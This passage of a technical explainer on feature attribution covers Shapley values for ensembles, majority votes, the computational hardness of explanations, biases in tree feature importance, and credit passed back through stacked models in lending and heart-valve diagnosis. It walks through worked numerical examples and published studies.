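where $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average over the 2,000 scored sentences and $\mu_j$ is its average over 100 baseline sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference between the averages is mostly sampling noise. If a feature has a weight of 2 and averages of 0.50 and 0.48, its score is 0.04. If chance had reversed the averages, the score would be −0.04. Increasing the feature raises the probe's output either way, and the weight shows this directly.

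The result is therefore strong evidence against averaging signed SHAP scores, but weaker evidence against using scores for single sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested single-sentence scores by removing features that were active in each sentence. For the linear probe, these scores had an average correlation of 0.14 with the direction of the effects, compared with −0.31 for the averaged scores. Even 0.14 is low, perhaps because SHAP explained the probe while the interventions changed GPT-2, so SHAP could be right about what the probe uses without describing what GPT-2 uses.

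Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to add or delete words that express a feeling. SHAP identified which features' activations had changed, with an AUC of 0.79 for additions but 0.52, close to chance, for deletions. GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so the deletions did affect the model. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, each too small to detect.

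### Adding up the scores of parts

A complete attribution would divide the credit between parts that compensate for one another. In the case of the indirect-object heads, if we treat the name movers as one player and the backups as another, the two would share the 1.30 that the margin loses when both are removed. Removing the name movers lowers the margin by 0.28 if the backups are present and by 1.00 if the backups are already gone, so the name movers' Shapley value is the average, 0.64. For the backups, the two figures are 0.30 and 1.02, and the average is 0.66.

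The values add up to 1.30, as completeness requires, and by these values the two groups are almost equally important. But neither value equals the effect of removing one group from the intact model, which is about 0.3 for each. The values also don't show that, in the intact model, the name movers directly add 2.52 to the margin while the backups add 0.57.

The effects of the two interventions don't simply add up under the dose account either. Replacing the Gemma neuron's activation in the undisturbed model raises the margin by about 0.9, because the neuron works against the right answer. At a core dose of 0, the same replacement raises the margin by only 0.2, so the two interventions together lower it by about 0.7 more than the sum of their separate effects. A connection that is always active is enough to cause this discrepancy, without anything switching on.

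In general, let $s$ and $t$ be the degree to which an experimenter has removed two parts, from 0 for intact to 1 for fully removed, and let $F(s,t)$ be the output. The interaction between the two removals is

$$F(1,1)-F(1,0)-F(0,1)+F(0,0)=\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,ds\,dt.$$

The separate effects add up exactly only if this integral is zero, for example when removing one part never changes the effect of removing the other. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) derives an expression of this kind for parts in different layers. Khemais tested a pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and found a measurable interaction in three of five examples of the indirect-object task.

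Adding up separate effects can also overstate the joint effect. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed sparse-autoencoder features from Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. The joint effect was 0.74 of the sum of the separate effects for pairs of features and 0.59 for triples. Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy, with several features carrying the same information. But features that depend on one another, like the factors in the product $x_1x_2$, would also have a joint effect smaller than the sum, so the ratio alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

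As with input features, an analyst has to remove parts together to find their joint effect, but even the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and about $10^{16}$ sets of eleven. The conditional test needs only 283 runs over the sample sentences in addition to the run with the intact model, but the analyst must already know which heads are mainly responsible for the behavior.

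## Why is a group of simple models harder to explain than one of them?

Combining models by averaging or voting can hide what each one does, and the combination rule determines how hard the result is to explain. The models cannot compensate for one another as attention heads do, because they do not receive one another's output.

An ensemble that averages its members' outputs is relatively easy to explain. Its Shapley values are the averages of its members' Shapley values, because the Shapley formula only adds, subtracts and weights expected outputs. But opposing effects from different members cancel in the average. The table shows two models and their average at the input $(1,1)$, with $(0,0)$ as the baseline.

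| Model | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2-x_1$ | −1 | 1 |
| Average, $x_2/2$ | 0 | 0.5 |

The score of 0 for $x_1$ is correct for the ensemble, whose output does not depend on $x_1$, but it hides the fact that both members depend on $x_1$. This matters if someone later changes the members' weights. Weighting them 60:40 instead of equally gives $0.2x_1+0.4x_2$. If $x_1$ is gender, a lender who had checked that its score was zero could introduce a dependence on gender without adding a new model. The calculation already produces the members' scores, so listing them next to their average would reveal the risk with no extra computation.

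### Majority votes

Voting breaks the link between the ensemble's scores and its members' scores. Suppose each of three members votes yes if its own feature is on, and the ensemble returns 1 if at least two vote yes. The baseline has all three features off.

| Input | Scores for the vote | Average of the members' scores | Single changes that reverse the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | None |
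| (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, 0) | (⅓, ⅓, 0) | Switching off $x_1$ or $x_2$ |

At (1, 1, 1), a feature changes the result only if it comes second in the order, which happens a third of the time. Each feature therefore scores ⅓, even though switching off any one of them still leaves a majority of two. At (1, 1, 0), the members' averaged scores add up to ⅔, the share of yes votes, but the result of the vote is 1, so averaging the members' scores no longer explains the output.

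Pairwise interaction scores do not distinguish a majority vote of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ from their plain average at (1, 1, 1). In the vote, turning on $x_1$ and $x_2$ together has an effect 1 larger than the sum of their separate effects if $x_3$ is off, and 1 smaller if $x_3$ is on. The Shapley interaction index averages these differences to 0. The plain average $(x_1+x_2+x_3)/3$ has the same Shapley values and also has zero interactions, but its output falls by ⅓ when any one feature is turned off, while the vote's output stays the same.

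Random forest implementations differ in how they combine their trees' predictions. According to its documentation, the widely used Python library scikit-learn averages the trees' probabilities, while the original 2001 design takes a vote. Averaging the trees' scores therefore explains the output of a scikit-learn forest, but not that of the original design.

### Five questions about a prediction

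In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) study how the time needed to explain a prediction grows with the size of the model. They treat an explanation as the answer to one of five precise questions. The answers below are for the three-member vote at (1, 1, 1).

- **Checking a sufficient reason.** Does fixing a given set of features guarantee the prediction, whatever values the others take? Fixing $x_1$ and $x_2$ does, but fixing $x_1$ alone does not.
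- **Smallest sufficient reason.** How few features can guarantee the prediction? Two.
- **Minimum change.** How few features must change to reverse the prediction? Two.
- **Counting completions.** With some features fixed, what share of the settings of the others keeps the prediction? With $x_1$ fixed, three out of four.
- **Shapley values.** What is each feature's score, assuming that the features are independent? If each is on half the time, each scores ⅙.

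| Question | One tree | Voting trees | One linear classifier | Voting linear classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial | coNP-complete | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Minimum change | Polynomial | NP-complete | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | Polynomial | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
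| Shapley values | Polynomial | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

"Polynomial" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. An NP-complete problem is as hard as solving a puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, and a coNP-complete problem is as hard as proving that such a puzzle has no solution. A $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problem is as hard as finding a choice that works against every possible response. A #P-complete problem is as hard as counting the solutions to such a puzzle, and a #P-hard problem is at least that hard. Every known algorithm for these harder problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

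Every question is harder to answer for a voting ensemble of trees than for a single tree. Computing Shapley values is already hard for a single linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold. If the weights are small whole numbers, the calculation becomes quick for one classifier but remains #P-hard for an ensemble.

The proof for Shapley values rests on completeness. Suppose that each of $d$ features is on half the time, and let $N$ be the number of inputs for which the ensemble returns 1. The average output is $N/2^d$, so

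$$N=2^d\Big(f(x)-\sum_i\phi_i\Big).$$

Any fast way of computing the Shapley values would therefore also give a fast way to count the inputs that the ensemble accepts. Counting is easy for one tree, since a leaf reached after three tests covers an eighth of all inputs, and a program can just add up the "yes" leaves. In a vote, each input reaches a leaf in every tree, so the program has to consider combinations of leaves.

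### The size and number of the members

Making the members smaller does not remove the difficulty, because it comes from the vote. Consider a rule that an input satisfies by meeting any one of ten conditions, such as "$x_1$ on, $x_4$ off and $x_7$ on". Bassan and colleagues build a tree for each condition and add nine trees that always vote yes. An input that meets at least one condition gets at least 10 yes votes out of 19, and any other input gets only nine, so the majority vote reproduces the rule exactly. Checking whether a rule of this kind covers every input is coNP-complete, even though each tree tests at most three features.

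Reducing the number of trees does help, because $k$ trees with $m$ leaves each have at most $m^k$ combinations of leaves to examine. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each have up to a billion combinations, which a computer can handle. A hundred trees with 30 leaves each have the same total number of leaves but up to about $10^{147}$ combinations. For any fixed number of trees, four of the five questions therefore take polynomial time, which places them in the complexity class XP. The fifth, finding the smallest sufficient reason, is NP-hard even for a single tree.

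The exponent in the running time still rises as trees are added. Bassan and colleagues show that the four questions are hard for W[1] or a closely related class, so probably no algorithm can keep the exponent fixed. They recommend using a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones when explanations matter. Using fewer trees may reduce accuracy, because a forest predicts well largely by averaging out the errors of many trees.

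Ensembles of linear classifiers become hard to explain with far fewer members. Two are enough to make it hard to check a sufficient reason or find the minimum change, while the proof for the smallest sufficient reason uses five. For example, if each feature has a whole number $z_i$ and $s$ is the total for the features that are on, one classifier can vote yes when $s<T$ and the other when $s>T$. If a tie counts as yes, the ensemble returns 0 only when $s$ is exactly $T$. With the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and $T=11$, this happens only when the first and third features are on and the second is off. Deciding whether the output can ever be 0 therefore means deciding whether some of the numbers add up to $T$, which is the NP-complete subset-sum problem.

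The result for two classifiers is limited because its proof needs weights with many digits. The proof relies on subset-sum, which a program can solve quickly when the numbers are small by keeping a list of the totals reached so far. Rounding the weights to two or three digits would therefore make the example easy to solve.

Neural networks don't have this gap. A program can turn an ensemble of networks into one larger network by placing them side by side and adding a final layer that takes the vote. Explaining a single network is already in the harder class for every question.

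All these results concern exact answers in the worst case, and an estimate is often enough. Testing 10,000 random settings estimates the share of completions with a standard error of at most half a percentage point, however large the ensemble. But sampling cannot provide a guarantee. With 50 features, the two linear classifiers might return 0 for only one input in $10^{15}$, and a random sample would almost certainly miss it. The hardness therefore matters most for guarantees such as "no change to these features could have altered the decision". Researchers have obtained such guarantees for tree ensembles by translating the ensembles into logic problems for specialised solvers, but the time a solver needs can still grow exponentially.

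Bassan and colleagues also measure interpretability by computing time alone. By their definition, a single tree with 10,000 leaves is interpretable, even though it is too large for a person to follow.

### Why TreeSHAP is still fast

How hard it is to compute Shapley values for a tree ensemble depends on which output they explain. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventional Shapley values take polynomial time if the output is the sum of the trees' raw scores, as in regression. They are hard to compute if the output is the class that wins the vote, even with a single input as the baseline. TreeSHAP explains the sum, so it can explain a model of 1,000 trees in a fraction of a second despite the hardness result.

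The same contrast exists between single models. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that exact SHAP values are tractable for linear regression but #P-hard for logistic regression, which differs only in passing the linear score through an S-shaped curve.

The term "soft voting" can obscure the distinction. Marzouk and colleagues use it for ensembles that output a summed score, and find these tractable to explain. Bassan and colleagues use it for ensembles that average probabilities and then apply a threshold, and find that these are still hard to explain. An analyst can therefore quickly explain the probability from a scikit-learn forest, but not the yes-or-no decision that a lender bases on it.

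The two outputs can give different rankings. Suppose two boosted loan models start at −3.5, add an amount for each of three features if it is on, and approve the applicant if the total is above zero. Both totals are 3.5 when all three features are on.

| Amounts added | Scores for the raw total | Scores for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| 4, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

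In the model that adds 3, 3 and 1, any two features are enough for approval, so the decision depends equally on all three. In the model that adds 4, 2 and 1, the first feature alone decides the outcome. Raw scores show how far each feature pushed the total, but not which features decided whether it passed the threshold. The SHAP library's documentation lists both a raw and a probability option, so a reader needs to know which one produced a chart. For XGBoost, a popular boosting library, the raw output of a two-class model is in log odds.

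### Two trees that compute the same function

Faster computation has another drawback when features are correlated. Marzouk and colleagues report that computing exact conditional Shapley values on a real dataset is NP-hard even for one tree. The original TreeSHAP avoids this by weighting each branch by its share of the training data, but the result then depends on the tree's structure.

Suppose the tree gives a disease risk of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else, and tests for fever first. If 40% of patients have both symptoms, 40% have neither, and 10% have each one alone, the average output is 32. When only the fever is known, the algorithm follows the fever branch, where 80% of patients have a cough, and returns 64. When only the cough is known, it weights the two fever branches equally, because half of all patients have a fever, and returns 40, even though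 80% of coughing patients have a fever. Fever's score is the average of the increases it produces without and with the cough known, $\tfrac12[(64-32)+(80-40)]=36$.

| Method | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Original TreeSHAP, fever tested first | 36 | 12 |
| Original TreeSHAP, cough tested first | 12 | 36 |
| Exact conditional values | 24 | 24 |
| Interventional values | 24 | 24 |

The two trees give every patient the same risk, but their top features differ. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes a similar pair of trees whose top features differ for at least 27% of data points. In an ensemble, some of these distortions may cancel if the trees test features in different orders, but a boosted model whose trees mostly start with the same feature would keep them. The interventional version avoids the problem because it depends only on the function the model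 computes.

### Ranking features across a whole forest

Many users want one ranking for the entire ensemble instead of scores for each prediction. Four measures are common:

- **Split count** is the number of times the trees split on a feature.
- **Gain** is the total reduction in training error from those splits. In classification forests it usually takes the form of Gini importance, based on how mixed the classes are in each branch.
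- **Permutation importance** is the rise in error after shuffling the feature's values among the cases.
- **Mean SHAP size** is the average size of the feature's SHAP values, ignoring signs.

XGBoost can measure a feature's importance by gain, split frequency, or "cover", which reflects the number of cases related to the feature. One model can therefore have three feature rankings, and SHAP can add another.

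Lundberg and colleagues use a second version of the disease tree, which adds 10 points of risk for a cough, to show how the measures conflict. The original tree tests fever first, but the new one tests cough first because cough now matters more. The results below assume that each combination of symptoms occurs in a quarter of patients.

| Measure | Original tree: fever, cough | New tree: fever, cough |
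|---|---|---|
| Split count | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Gain (fall in mean squared error) | 400, 800 | 800, 625 |
| Permutation (rise in mean squared error) | 1,600, 1,600 | 1,600, 2,050 |
| Mean SHAP size | 20, 20 | 20, 25 |

Cough has a larger effect in the new tree, but its split count and gain both fall. Lundberg and colleagues call this inconsistency. Gain credits each split with reducing the error left by the splits above it, so it measures the features in only one order, and the symptom lower in the tree gets the credit for their joint effect. Permutation and SHAP both correctly rank cough higher.

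They also compared the measures on a boosted model that scored the sentiment of airline tweets from 1,686 words. For each of 2,928 test tweets, they replaced the feature that a measure identified as the most negative influence and recorded how much the score rose. Gain and permutation both selected "thank", whose absence lowers the score, while split count selected "to". SHAP produced the largest total rise, but the comparison favours it because it could select a different word for each tweet, while the other three had to use one word throughout. Split count still clearly failed by selecting "to", since common words give a tree many opportunities to split even when they are weak indicators of sentiment.

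### Features with many values

Split count and gain also favour features with many possible values. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) simulated datasets of 120 cases with five features: a continuous one and four with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. None was related to the outcome. Over 1,000 runs, both measures still gave higher importance to features with more categories, and the bias was stronger for Gini importance, the gain measure. Permutation importance averaged about zero for every feature, but varied most for the one with 20 categories, so a single dataset could make that feature look important.

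One cause is that a feature with more categories gives a tree more ways to split the data. There is only one way to divide two categories into two groups, but there are 524,287 ways to divide 20, and the best of so many splits will often look good by luck. Another cause is bootstrap sampling, the random resampling used in bagging. It repeats some cases and omits others, which exaggerates chance patterns, especially in features with many categories.

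This cannot be the whole explanation, because *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) found the same trend in trees that choose their features and cut-points at random. Estimates of how much a split reduces impurity are also biased when each branch has few cases. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (2019) reports positive gain for all five useless features in forests trained on 1,000 cases.

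The bias can hide a real effect. In a second simulation, Strobl and colleagues made the two-category feature informative. When it shifted the chance of a positive outcome from 30% to 70%, Gini importance still failed to identify it, while permutation importance ranked it first in 93% of runs. When the shift was only from 45% to 55%, permutation importance ranked it first in 19% of runs, no better than choosing one of the five features at random. A different kind of forest, which selects features by a statistical test and samples without repeats, raised the two figures to 99% and 37%.

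The same conflict appears in real data on *Titanic* passengers. In *Unbiased variable importance for random forests* (2020), Gini importance ranks the passenger's ID number third, while permutation importance does not rank it that high. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* adds a column of random numbers to similar data. Gini importance ranks this column among the top features, but permutation importance on test data is near zero for it and highest for sex and ticket class.

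Gini importance is partly right here, because the random numbers helped the forest memorise some of the training data. The memorising shows in the forest's accuracy, which was 100% on the training passengers but only 81% on the test passengers. Permutation also gave the random column noticeably more importance on the training data than on the test data. When scikit-learn's developers required at least 20 passengers in each leaf, the memorising stopped and the column's importance fell. A measure based on training data thus partly shows what the forest uses, while permutation on test data shows what helps it predict new cases. Mean SHAP size does not use the true outcomes, so it can also give weight to a feature that the forest uses only to memorise noise.

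*The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) describes a version of Gini importance that removes the bias towards features with many categories and takes almost no longer to compute. Permutation importance has a separate bias towards correlated features. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) reduce it in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* by changing how they shuffle the values. A simpler check is to add a shuffled copy of each feature before training. The copy has the same number of distinct values as the original but no information about the outcome, so a feature that scores no higher than its copy probably got its score by chance.

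## What do attributions show and hide in a stacked ensemble?

In a stacked ensemble, an attribution can describe the meta-model, a single base model, or the whole pipeline from the original features to the final output. These attributions can all be correct and still look contradictory. Suppose base model A returns $x_1$, base model B returns $x_1+x_2$, and the meta-model returns B's prediction minus A's. At the input $(3,1)$, A returns 3, B returns 4, and the stack returns 1. At the baseline, $(0,0)$, all three return 0.

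| Explanation | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-model | −3 for A, 4 for B | 1 |
| Base model A | 3 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ | 3 |
| Base model B | 3 for $x_1$, 1 for $x_2$ | 4 |
| Whole pipeline | 0 for $x_1$, 1 for $x_2$ | 1 |
| Average of the base models' scores | 3 for $x_1$, 0.5 for $x_2$ | 3.5 |

The pipeline scores are needed to see how the features affect the stack's output. The two uses of $x_1$ cancel, so the output is simply $x_2$. Averaging the base models' scores gives $x_1$ six times the score of $x_2$, but these are the scores for a different ensemble, which averages A and B and returns 3.5. Because Shapley values are additive, the base models' scores can be combined for a linear meta-model, but only with the meta-model's own weights, which here are −1 and 1.

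As in an averaged ensemble, the score of zero hides both base models' dependence on $x_1$. If A's data feed is out of date and gives $x_1$ as 2, while B receives the correct value of 3, the stack returns $4-2=2$, twice the correct output. The meta-level scores show that the output is a small difference between two large predictions, but they don't include the original features.

### A heart-valve stack explained at two levels

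Explaining each level of a stacked ensemble separately does not explain the whole pipeline. In *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography*, Nikolaidis, Sachpekidis and colleagues (2026) used ultrasound clips from 90 patients to detect aortic valves with two leaflets (bicuspid) instead of the usual three (tricuspid). Five video networks each output one probability for each class. Five meta-models take these ten probabilities as inputs, and the stack averages their outputs.

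The team made Grad-CAM maps for the video networks, and the maps mostly highlighted the valve and the base of the aorta. They then applied KernelSHAP to the meta-level. A Grad-CAM map shows which regions are linked to one network's bicuspid probability, and the SHAP scores show how much that probability contributed to the final answer. Neither shows how much a region contributed to the final answer. A region could raise one network's bicuspid probability and still lower the stack's, as $x_1$ does through model A.

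The largest meta-level scores belonged to the tricuspid probabilities of three networks, and Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that the stack detects bicuspid valves mainly by discounting confident tricuspid predictions. But each network's two probabilities add up to 1, so either one can be calculated from the other. Let $p_B$ and $p_T$ be the bicuspid and tricuspid probabilities from one network. The three meta-models below return the same output as one another for every prediction the network can make. Their scores are for $p_B=0.9$ and $p_T=0.1$, with a baseline of 0.5 for both.

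| Meta-model | Score of $p_B$ | Score of $p_T$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_B$ | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| $1-p_T$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $\tfrac12p_B+\tfrac12(1-p_T)$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

KernelSHAP separates the two probabilities by running the meta-model on impossible pairs, such as 0.9 and 0.5, which don't sum to 1. The attribution each probability receives therefore depends on how training happened to divide the weight between two columns that carry the same information. Treating each network's two probabilities as one feature would avoid the problem.

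### Passing credit back through the stack

One way to explain the whole pipeline is to run KernelSHAP or LIME on it as if it were a single model. This requires access to every model in the stack, and each perturbed copy of the input has to pass through all of them. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen and colleagues propose a faster method, the generalised rescale rule, which extends DeepLIFT from the layers of a network to any series of linear models, trees and networks. For a stack with base models $f_1,\dots,f_K$, it works as follows:

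1. Run the base models on the input $x$ and on a baseline $x'$, and record the change in each prediction, $f_k(x)-f_k(x')$.
2. Treat the base predictions as the meta-model's features and compute their scores, $\psi_k$. These add up to the change in the final output.
3. Divide each $\psi_k$ by the change in that base model's prediction. This gives the credit per unit of change. If the prediction did not change, set the credit to zero.
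4. Score the original features separately for each base model. Call the score of feature $i$ in model $k$ $\phi_i^{(k)}$.
5. Multiply these scores by the credit per unit and add them up over the base models:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{k}\frac{\psi_k}{f_k(x)-f_k(x')}\,\phi_i^{(k)}.$$

6. Repeat with many baselines and average the results.

In the example with A and B, the meta-level scores are −3 and 4 and the predictions changed by 3 and 4, so the credit per unit of change is −1 for A and 1 for B. The final scores are $-1\times(3,0)+1\times(3,1)=(0,1)$, the same as the exact pipeline scores. The rule is always exact if every model in the series is linear.

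Each model can use any fast method that suits it, such as TreeSHAP for trees or DeepLIFT for networks, as long as the method satisfies completeness. Step 5 then distributes exactly $\psi_k$ among the features, so the final scores are complete too.

In step 6, averaging the baselines before computing the scores can give a different answer. Take $f(x)=x^2$ at $x=1$, with baselines of −1 and 1. The output is 1 at the input and at both baselines, so the score against each baseline is 0. The average baseline is 0, where the output is also 0, so using it would give a score of 1.

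### Hidden scores in a lending model

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on data about homeowners who had applied for a line of credit. They simulated a chain of three companies. One company uses boosted trees to produce a fraud score from three features, and another uses a neural network to produce a credit score from nine. The third company, a bank, uses boosted trees to combine both scores with the remaining features and predict whether the applicant will repay.

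When the team explained only the bank's model, the fraud and credit scores ranked among the most important features. An applicant could do little with that information, because the scores come from other companies' models. When the team traced the attributions back to the original features, they found that the fraud score depended heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account. The credit score depended on the time since the applicant's last missed payment.

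The companies would not have to share their models to do this. The bank could send each company the credit for its score, which the company could divide among its own features and return. The bank and the companies would need to agree on a common set of baseline applicants. KernelSHAP and LIME could not explain the chain unless one institution had access to all three models.

The original features can still need interpretation. In the pipeline's explanation, a low number of months since the last missed payment counted in an applicant's favour. This seems backwards, but it may be because the dataset uses negative codes for applicants with no missed payments.

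### A base model that lowers the output

Chen and colleagues also stacked five neural networks that predict mortality from US health surveys. They tried a plain average, a logistic regression and boosted trees as the meta-model, and the boosted trees were the most accurate. The logistic regression relied mainly on the two most accurate networks, but in the boosted trees, high predictions from one of those two networks lowered the final output.

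In the example with A and B, A's prediction has a negative score because the meta-model uses it to remove the part of B's prediction that comes from $x_1$. The boosted trees may similarly use one network to correct the others, so that network's negative score does not mean that it had learned mortality risk backwards. Scores for the original features would not reveal this correction, since they combine the effects of all five networks. A developer who planned to replace or retrain that network would need to know about it, because a change that raised the network's predictions could lower the stack's.

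### Speed and accuracy of the rescale rule

The rule was much faster than the general methods in both stacks below, and it did about as well as KernelSHAP or better on ablation tests. These tests took the features with the largest positive or negative scores and replaced their values with averages.

| Stack | Speed | Ablation test |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and credit scores feeding a bank's model | Several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP, about ten times faster than LIME | Close to KernelSHAP, much better than LIME |
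| Image network feeding boosted trees, to recognise the digit 0 | At least about ten times faster than both | Better than both |

The rescale rule's success against KernelSHAP does not show that its scores are closer to the exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP's estimates contain random error, which shrinks as the number of samples grows. The rescale rule has no sampling error for a given set of baselines, but the published version of the work describes it as biased, meaning its scores can differ from the exact values however long it runs.

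Passing credit back through a stack one model at a time can give credit to an input that has no effect on the output. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be 0 or 1, let the base model return $h=2x_1+x_2$, and let the meta-model return 1 if $h$ is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. Moving from the baseline $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ raises $h$ from 0 to 3 and the output from 0 to 1, so the credit per unit of $h$ is ⅓. The base model's attribution scores are 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, and multiplying them by ⅓ gives ⅔ and ⅓. But the output always equals $x_1$, whatever the value of $x_2$, so the exact Shapley values are 1 and 0.

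The rule gives the wrong scores because it spreads the credit for $h$ evenly over its rise from 0 to 3, although only the crossing at 2 matters. It also breaks the requirement that models with identical outputs get identical scores. A model that just returned $x_1$ would have the same outputs as this stack but would get the correct scores of 1 and 0.

The rule can also make the opposite error. Suppose the base model returns $x_1-x_2$ and the meta-model turns negative numbers into zero. At $(1,1)$ the base prediction is 0, the same as at the baseline, so the rule gives both features a score of zero. The Shapley values are ½ and −½, because $x_1$ raises the output when $x_2$ is 0, and changing $x_2$ to 1 then cancels the increase.

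DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule fixes this second case. It groups the positive and negative contributions to $h$, computes exact Shapley values for the two groups, and divides each group's value among its members in proportion to their contributions. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, tested a modified version on a function that adds four features and a constant and sets negative totals to zero. Its scores were much closer to the exact values than the rescale rule's. RevealCancel would not help with the threshold at 2, because both contributions there are positive and fall into the same group.

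Chen and colleagues see their rule as better suited to debugging and finding leads for further study than to high-stakes decisions, for which they suggest running an exact method to completion or using an interpretable model. Lending is a high-stakes use, but they argue that both alternatives may be infeasible when several companies own the models.

### An alternative for mixed ensembles

Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), who worked at the lending software company ZestFinance, wanted to explain stacks that mix trees with neural networks. Integrated Gradients cannot explain a tree, because a tree's output is flat between splits and jumps at them, and TreeSHAP cannot explain a neural network. In *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, they extend Integrated Gradients to functions with jumps and prove that, under their axioms, theirs is the only correct method for such mixtures.

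Lenders often convert a model's raw score into a rank so that they can approve a fixed share of applicants. This conversion adds another nonlinear step, which makes even a plain weighted sum of trees and networks difficult to explain.

However, Integrated Gradients, which averages slopes along a line, does not reproduce Shapley values. If a steep but smooth curve replaces the threshold at 2, it gives ⅔ and ⅓, the same as the rescale rule. Those scores are reasonable if the features can take values between 0 and 1, since $x_2$ then affects when $h$ crosses the threshold, but misleading if the features can only be on or off.

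### A credit-risk stack with five base models

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, traced a stack's explanations through to a written summary for a loan officer. They used a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications, 22% of which ended in default. The stack had five base models, four boosted tree ensembles with different settings and one neural network, and a small network combined their predictions.

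The stack is much harder to explain than the best single model, a random forest, and it predicted default only slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.954 against 0.940. At the thresholds the researchers chose, the stack caught six more of the 1,422 defaults in the test set and wrongly flagged four fewer good applicants.

Pratama and Tseng ran SHAP on the whole pipeline because no single base model makes the decision. They used a version of SHAP that adds features in random orders. They explained 100 applications with SHAP and 50 with LIME, then ranked the 17 inputs by average importance.

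LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features. Two random lists would share about six, and would share eight or more only about 5% of the time, so the overlap is probably not luck. But the agreement in how the two methods ordered those eight features was not significantly better than chance. They put 20 of the 28 pairs in the same order and 8 in opposite orders, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.43, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned their home outright, came eleventh under SHAP, and SHAP's top feature, the size of the loan relative to income, came third under LIME.

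Some of the difference may come from comparing averages over 100 applications with averages over 50. The models themselves are a less likely cause, because the SHAP rankings for the five base models agreed much more closely with one another (average τ of 0.78).

The system then averaged the two methods' rescaled scores and passed the four largest to the language model that wrote the summary. Pratama and Tseng criticise this step of their own design. When two methods identify the same features as important but rank them differently, the average is a third ranking that neither method produced.

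### Why the sign for income varies

For each feature, Pratama and Tseng counted how often its SHAP score had its more common sign across the 100 applicants. The share was 79% for the loan's size relative to income and 76% for loan grade, but only 53% for income. They call the sign for income unstable and close to a coin flip, although they accept that some of the variation reflects real interactions. The figure compares different applicants, however, so it doesn't show whether any one applicant's score is unreliable. At least three things can produce it:

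- **Position relative to the baseline.** Suppose that each extra $10,000 of income lowers the predicted risk by one point for everyone, and the average income is $60,000. Someone on $50,000 gets a score of +1 and someone on $70,000 gets −1. If half the applicants earn more than the average, the signs split evenly, even though the model is linear and the scores are exact.
- **Interaction.** Two applicants with the same income can get opposite signs because they differ in other ways. Pratama and Tseng suggest that income raises the predicted risk when the loan is large and lowers it otherwise.
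- **Sampling error.** The same applicant gets different signs when the analyst repeats the calculation with new random samples.

Only sampling error makes the explanation itself unstable. An analyst could check for it by explaining the same applicants several times, which the study did not do. Plotting income scores against income would help separate the other two causes. If position relative to the baseline were the cause, the sign of the score would change at about the same income for everyone.

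Attribution scores can change with the comparison group, even when there is no error. When Chen and colleagues explained a mortality model by comparing a 74-year-old man with the general population, age and sex had large scores. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less and physical activity mattered more.

The credit model is itself unstable. Small random changes to the inputs, which Pratama and Tseng describe as 1% in strength, moved the predicted probability by 7.8 percentage points on average. Two nearly identical applicants can therefore get different predictions, and faithful explanations of those predictions should differ too.

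### The missing prior default

A record of a previous default ranked 16th of the 17 inputs in the SHAP results, although it was one of the strongest predictors in a logistic regression on the same data. Pratama and Tseng say this is because the inputs also include loan grade, a rating from A to G that already reflects the applicant's credit history and interest rate. With the grade included, the default record adds much less to the stack's predictions. A rejection notice based on the SHAP scores would mention the grade but leave out the previous default that contributed to it, which could mislead the applicant even though the notice would describe the stack accurately.

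Loan grade therefore has the same role as the credit score in the bank's model. It is the output of an earlier assessment, and the explanation stops at the grade. The rescale rule could pass the grade's attribution back to the default record if the lender supplied the grade's formula. Without the formula, conditional Shapley values would give the default record some attribution because it is correlated with the grade, but would not show how the lender used it.

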